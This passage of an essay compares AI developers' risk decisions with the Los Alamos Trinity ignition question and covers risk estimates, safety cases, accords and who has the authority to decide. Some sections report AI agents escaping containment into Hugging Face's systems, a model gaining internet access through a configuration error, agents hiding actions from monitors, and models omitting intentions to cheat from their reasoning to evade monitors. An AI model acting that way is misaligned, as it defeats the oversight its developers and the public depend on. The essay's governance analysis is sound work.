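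Some of this spread arises because people are answering different questions. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, and a guess may or may not assume that someone builds superintelligence. A person who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of superintelligence this century, and an 80 per cent chance of losing control of it, would put the overall risk at 20 per cent. That could explain why *Scaling Laws* lists Hinton among those who think loss of control is the default outcome of superintelligence, even though his published figure is much lower. It can't explain the gap between LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's.

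The Berkeley physicists also disagreed at first, but Bethe could work through the calculation and show Teller his mistake. Yampolskiy and LeCun have no common calculation in which either could find the other's mistake, and this is a more serious problem than the disagreement itself.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They reasoned that a probability can be based on past events, as when an insurer uses accident records, or, for something new, there may be a theory to base it on. Without either, an estimate is only somebody's judgement, and they thought that writing it as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. They also argued that governments should not impose burdensome restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people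 can reject.

Aviation provides an example of a well-founded risk estimate. The summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* notes that American rules require civilian aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. About 300,000 hours without a death would support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, and the world's airlines fly that many hours within days. Nobody will ever have a comparable record for superintelligences. The physicists had no record of atomic explosions before Trinity either, but they did have a theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has much less force against LA-602 than against p(doom).

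I find their case against the individual numbers convincing. Nobody should prefer a policy because the risk is 15 per cent rather than 10. It is less clear what developers should do, because a company that trains its next model without an estimate still accepts whatever the risk is. It behaves as if the risk were below the highest level it would tolerate, whether or not it has written down either number. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon with no idea where the edge is. The driver can't calculate the chance of going over, and Häggström thinks this is a reason to stop the car.

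His comparison assumes there is a canyon, which LeCun disputes. But deciding whether a risk exceeds a limit can be easier than estimating the risk. The American limit for serious damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 a year. Someone who can't tell whether the risk from superintelligence is 1 per cent or 50 per cent can still say that it is far above that limit. Only people who think the risk is smaller than about one in 10,000 need a more exact figure to say whether AI would meet the standard for reactors, and they have no calculation either.

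In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to the question itself, rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully companies train their systems, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

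He is right that this is a difference from 1945. Oppenheimer could not make nitrogen less reactive, whereas a developer can make its systems safer or more dangerous, so the Compton constant depends partly on what developers do. But aviation accident rates also depend on airlines' choices, and regulators still measure them. "Very small" is also a claim about quantity. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but not that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

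One of Amodei's own examples shows how hard it is to quantify AI risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports his announcement that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay probably lowered the risk, but nobody can say whether it did so by a tenth or by nine tenths.

### Ratings and safety cases

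AI developers mostly publish ratings of their models' dangerous capabilities instead of a probability of disaster. Each of the large companies has a safety framework that sets out levels of dangerous capability and the precautions required at each level. When a company releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and often states which level the model has reached. The level indicates roughly what the model could help someone do, or do by itself.

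*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found that the first version of Anthropic's framework set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. It also noted that attacking a model to find its weaknesses has basic limits as a test, and that several models that had each passed alone might cause a catastrophe by acting together. The frameworks have changed since then, but this last problem is hard to fix in a document that rates one model at a time. The designers of the Castle Bravo device made a similar mistake when they missed what a sequence of reactions would do.

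Safety cases are closer to LA-602. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write them before developing or deploying a system, and defined "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk. Somebody must still decide what is acceptable, as with Compton's threshold, but a safety case doesn't have to produce a single number. It can set out the developer's assumptions so that others can challenge the weakest point.

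Modern AI systems learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and a program rewards success. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

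Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own containment systems, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor models live so that an alert can stop a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, and not to a model's use inside the company or by the public. The precautions are sensible, but listing them does not show that they are enough. LA-602, by contrast, gives its result as a margin that readers can compare with their doubts about the inputs. Mowshowitz thought the proposal would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but didn't know whether it would be sufficient.

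The timing is better than at Los Alamos, at least in principle. OpenAI wants its documentation finished before a run continues, whereas the fullest surviving argument about the atmosphere is dated thirteen months after the test. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had begun to use safety cases by November. It also described a safety review before employees use a research model and another before public release.

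In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be contained during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. It still depends heavily on isolating its models during training, but combines this with other protections so that if one fails, others can prevent harm.

Layers of protection, like separate safety arguments, help most when they fail for different reasons. But every layer has to work against the same AI system, which may get better at defeating all of them as it becomes more capable. For example, OpenAI's monitors work best when a model writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning. A model that had learned to leave this out would be harder to catch, and might also look better behaved in alignment tests.

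In a second failure, in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and fixed previously unknown flaws that they found. It resumed training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that later that month METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

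## Whether the physicists' example entitles AI developers to decide alone

AI developers could cite the Los Alamos physicists to defend deciding alone. Teller noticed a possible catastrophe in his own project, and the people best able to judge it worked through the physics and concluded that it couldn't happen. They went ahead without a public vote, they were right, and few people now blame them for not holding one. By this argument, a company that finds a possible catastrophe in its own work and checks it with equal care may go ahead too.

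The argument depends only on whether a company could do this, not on whether any has yet. It is also a challenge to anyone who admires how Bethe and Konopinski handled the question to explain why the same conduct would be wrong at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Taking as much care as the Manhattan Project's physicists did would not by itself entitle AI developers to decide alone, because care alone didn't justify the Trinity test. The physicists' care produced a useful answer because nitrogen is simple enough that they could put an upper limit on how fast it can react. AI developers could work just as hard and end up with only a guess. A company that has looked carefully and still can't tell whether its system is safe has no better claim to release it than it had before it looked. The precedent therefore covers only developers whose answer is as good as the physicists' was, and no company has such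 an answer for superintelligence.

### Judging the method by one success

In his report on the bomb, Ord distinguishes between judging the atomic scientists' actions by what they knew at the time and judging them with hindsight. The argument from precedent relies on hindsight. To show that small groups can reliably check their own work, a defender of the argument would have to look at how such groups did on other questions, and Ord's history of the wartime bomb programmes contains several failures.

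For two years the American programme considered only a uranium bomb that used slow neutrons. It would have fizzled, because the heat would have driven the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. British physicists pointed out the problem and solved it. British and German physicists each made mistakes in measuring how well graphite slows neutrons, which Ord calls a relatively easy measurement. The Americans corrected the British, but nobody corrected the Germans, who kept depending on heavy water. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged Germany's only supply of it. Soviet physicists had the wrong reactor layout until 1943, when their spies brought them a better one.

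The scientists in these programmes were very able, but in each case where they recovered from a mistake, the correction came from another country's programme. These cases are good evidence that outside checks find mistakes a closed group overlooks. They are not a fair sample, since historians remember the errors that mattered, and none involved a calculation with margins as large as Trinity's. AI developers can arrange outside checks more easily than the physicists could, because they aren't working under wartime secrecy and several companies employ people who could understand each other's work.

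### Whose authority the physicists had

The physicists worked for a government that had deliberately excluded them from policy decisions. When Vannevar Bush brought Roosevelt the British report on the bomb, Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small committee of senior officials. Bush then told the scientists that their job was to help make the bomb, not to consider or suggest policy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak observes in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023) that the government trusted the scientists' pen-and-paper calculations enough to spend about 2 billion dollars on them, but distrusted the scientists' politics and spied on them throughout.

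If the physicists acted under the state's authority, they were experts serving an elected government, and a private AI company can't claim that authority. If they settled the question of ignition among themselves, as they seem to have done, their own right to do so is in doubt, so it can't justify AI developers deciding alone.

A defender could answer that most people think the physicists behaved acceptably, whatever their formal authority. If so, that judgement probably depends on the war and on the belief that there was never any risk. People might judge a company in peacetime differently if its chief executive put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

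A favourable answer would also settle less about AI than it did about the Trinity test. Once the physicists had ruled out ignition, nobody in Brazil or India had anything further to fear from the test itself. Häggström (2025) points out this difference in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He expects the AI companies' plans to cause havoc in every part of the labour market and transform society, even if they succeed and nobody dies. The public would therefore still have plenty to decide even if someone proved that an AI system would not kill anyone.

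Barak notes that AI can help with almost any goal, whereas an atomic bomb is good only for destruction. This difference favours the developers, because the public might agree to far more risk from AI than from a weapon. But a company that expects the public to agree has little reason to decide without asking.

### Trinity as a warning

Häggström treats Trinity as the one striking precedent for the choice AI companies now face, which he describes as risking literally everything on the planet. He compares Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge with a family in the back and suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least gives the family a chance to refuse, as any sane passenger would.

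Häggström accepts that the Trinity test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but objects that "those in charge did not know that". As evidence, he quotes the closing request for further work in LA-602 and writes that the project went ahead despite it, but the report is dated thirteen months after the test. Teller's letter of October 1945 and Hawkins's later remarks to Ellsberg are better evidence for his point because they don't depend on this mistake in chronology.

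He sees a similarity between LA-602 and the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Both reports call for more research, but scientists end many papers that way, so the resemblance doesn't show much. The size of the remaining danger is what matters, and for GPT-4 it was probably very small.

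Häggström's discussion of acceptable risk is stronger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI, and has put his own at 2 per cent. That is more than 6,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. Häggström warns that if each new model carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, if the risks were independent). Aaronson and Compton both thought carefully about the matter, and such a large gap between their limits is a good reason not to let any one person's limit bind everybody else.

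Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He doesn't require each person's consent, because that would give everyone a veto. He is vague about what result would count as consent, and no electorate voted on cars or electricity. But his proposal points to a difference that the argument from precedent leaves out. The physicists' best excuse for not asking the public was that a debate in 1945 would have revealed a secret weapon to an enemy. AI companies can't use that excuse, because they have discussed the dangers of AI in public for years.

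Ord draws his lessons more cautiously. He offers the history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. He credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously, which he thinks some scientific teams would not have done. He also considers it a large mistake to have shut the scientists out of policy, because much of the best thinking about the bomb came from them. He would have commissioned their written advice and left the government free to ignore it. He would also have let the red team he proposed for the atmospheric question argue that even a small remaining chance was too great. Experts would then have had more influence than in 1945, but not the final decision.

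### Rivals, benefits and slow governments

AI developers give three main reasons for pressing ahead, but only one of them, that governments are slow, is a reason to decide alone. A physicist who feared a German bomb, for example, could still have told Stimson about the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

Fear of rivals is the reason with the closest wartime parallel. Otto Frisch, who helped start the British programme, said he had carried on because there was a war and some German scientists had probably had the same idea. Ord thinks this was reasonable given what people knew at the time, even though signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German project and Soviet spies later used the results. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

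Amodei made a modern version of the case in his November essay. He argued that Anthropic could lower the overall risk by showing that careful practices are possible, because competition for staff and customers would then push other companies to copy them. He calls this a "race to the top". He admitted that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and thinks even the best current practice is far from adequate.

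Whether such a company helps depends on how much competition increases the risk. Suppose a careful company would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its careless rival a 20 per cent chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it competes and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 12.5 per cent. But if competition hurries both companies, so that their risks rise to 10 and 30 per cent, the overall risk is 20 per cent, the same as if the careful company had stayed out.

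Companies are also poor judges of which of them is the most careful. Häggström recounts how distrust of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. The founders of each may have been sincere, but at most one of these companies can be the most careful.

The argument about rivals also has to be revised when the facts change, and it wasn't after Groves learned how little progress the Germans had made. In September 2026, Alberto claimed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated the field and that China was so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead. If he is right, the most dangerous rivals are under the same government, which could slow them all at once.

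Critics sometimes underrate the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about AI, a delay would mean more deaths. Suppose that a year's delay led to 10 million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that equals, in expected deaths, a 0.12 per cent chance of extinction. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so on his own figures the benefits are a reason to slow down.

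The benefits and the danger also fall on different people. A patient with a fatal illness might sensibly accept a 2 per cent chance of human extinction for a cure. A healthy ten-year-old has much less to gain and just as much to lose, and the patient can't consent on the child's behalf.

The slowness of governments is the only reason that bears directly on who decides. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He argues in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

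That is a fair case for temporary standards, but the physicists' example gives it little support. The physicists had three years to tell an official. The companies are in a better position because they have told governments about the danger and are waiting for them to act. But the companies also set the pace that legislators can't match. No company controls that pace alone, as Amodei would point out, but each can avoid increasing it.

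### When people disagree about what would be a disaster

Teller, Bethe, Compton and Bridgman disagreed about how likely the bomb was to ignite the atmosphere, how carefully to check and how much risk to accept, but all of them regarded ignition as the worst possible outcome. The main dispute was therefore about how likely ignition was, a factual question that the physicists knew more about than anyone else.

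People don't agree in the same way about AI replacing humanity. Lovely (2024) reports in *Kan mänskligheten överleva AI?* that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, regards superintelligent AI as simply the next step in evolution. Page has dismissed attempts to protect humanity from extinction by AI as sentimental and a form of discrimination between species. Lovely also discusses Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has spoken of AI as humanity's successor. Both men helped to build the industry, but most people would be horrified by the idea.

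Suppose a company could calculate, as firmly as LA-602 and with better data, that its next system had a 30 per cent chance of replacing humanity. Häggström would regard that outcome as the worst event in history, while someone with Page's views might regard it as progress. They could both accept the calculation and still disagree about whether to switch the system on.

The earlier formula for an acceptable risk, p = B/L, has the same limitation. It works only if L, the loss in the catastrophe, is a harm. Someone who welcomes succession thinks L is negative. For that person the formula gives no upper limit on the risk, and a higher chance of succession makes the project more attractive.

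Part of the disagreement is factual. A future full of machines that feel nothing would appeal to fewer people than one full of happy and curious minds, and engineers cannot yet test which of these an AI system would bring about. Even if they could, people would still disagree about whether the happiness of new minds could make up for the loss of existing ones, whether it matters that the successors are not human, and whether it would be better for humanity to fade out over centuries than to die in a week.

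Skill at training neural networks doesn't help answer these questions. An engineer can correctly calculate that explosives will bring down a house without damaging the ones next to it, but that gives no reason to think the family living there wants a new house.

Bethe could show Teller his mistake because they agreed on what would count as one, but philosophers have no comparable way to settle what a human future is worth. The question of succession's value may also have a correct answer, and a few people might find it before everyone else. Even then, they would not be entitled to decide for everyone, just as a stranger who knew that a family would be happier elsewhere would have no right to demolish their house.

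A vote would be better than a company's decision, but it would not fully solve the problem, because a majority that chose succession would be choosing the deaths or displacement of everyone who voted against it. Replacement would also be irreversible, whereas later generations could reconsider a refusal. Supporters of succession could answer that waiting is irreversible too, for people who die in the meantime and for minds that never exist. Those losses justify some urgency in the discussion, but they don't give a handful of people who favour succession the authority to end it.

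### What developers say about their own authority

No developer has openly claimed a right to replace humanity, and the leaders of the largest companies mostly describe their own power as a problem. In November 2025, an interviewer on *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. He answered that nobody had, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. Two months later he published an essay doubting that our institutions were mature enough for the power that AI would give them (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

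Amodei has also openly acknowledged the companies' control over information. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes him as saying that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Bethe and Teller had the same control over what officials knew about the risk to the atmosphere, and there is no record of either regretting it.

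These statements count in Amodei's favour, but a person can sincerely regret having a power while continuing to use it. He also has a lot of money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) had already warned against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". The physicists owned no shares in the bomb, though they had other strong reasons to want it to work.

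### Attempts to share the decision in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such work.

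The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the employees wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause. They also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Amodei signed too. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

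The nearest wartime equivalent is the petition that Szilard and 69 others addressed to Truman on 17 July 1945, the day after Trinity. They asked him not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. According to Ord, the petition never reached Truman, and it encouraged Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the other signers. If a similar letter about the atmosphere had reached Truman, he would have learned that the question existed. The letter would not have improved the calculation, and the physicists who thought ignition impossible would have had no reason to sign it.

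In his September essay, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed to begin with embedded evaluators, outside specialists with the same sort of continuing access as employees, who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. The democracies would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

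An embedded evaluator would have been very useful at Los Alamos. Hamming questioned the untested formulas, but the man who had brought him the calculation wanted only the arithmetic checked. An evaluator could have put the same objection in writing and demanded an answer before the test. But secrecy would have limited who could read the objection, and the evaluator would have had no more right than Bethe to decide how much risk was acceptable.

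On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems found. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing.

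At Los Alamos, such an accord would have required an outsider to examine the calculation and a committee to hear the result. Neither seems to have happened in 1945. The committee would still have been part of the project, much as the board committees are part of the companies. Its members could have asked better questions than anyone put to Bethe, but they would have been no more answerable to the people at risk.

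The accord also gives developers a new argument. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company could now say that an elected president has heard the warnings and told it to go ahead. This claim is stronger than the physicists' in one respect, because Roosevelt approved the bomb before anyone had thought it might ignite the atmosphere. But Trump represents only about 4 per cent of the world's people, and letting companies police themselves doesn't mean he has judged a particular risk acceptable.

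Other governments have not filled the gap. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", which is to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations and report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. It also notes that in June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced models before release. Under an equivalent system in 1945, someone outside Los Alamos would have considered the question of ignition before the test if the physicists had chosen to take part.

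In November Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He proposed legislation that would require companies to host such evaluators, assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and observe speed limits that prevent AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving themselves. Legal duties of this kind would have changed more in 1945 than any voluntary promise, because the physicists would have had to give officials a written assessment before Trinity.

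In the same essay, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Compton and Oppenheimer made each other a very similar promise by the lake in 1942. They and their colleagues alone judged whether the condition had been met, and unless legislators act on Amodei's proposals, he and his colleagues will do the same.
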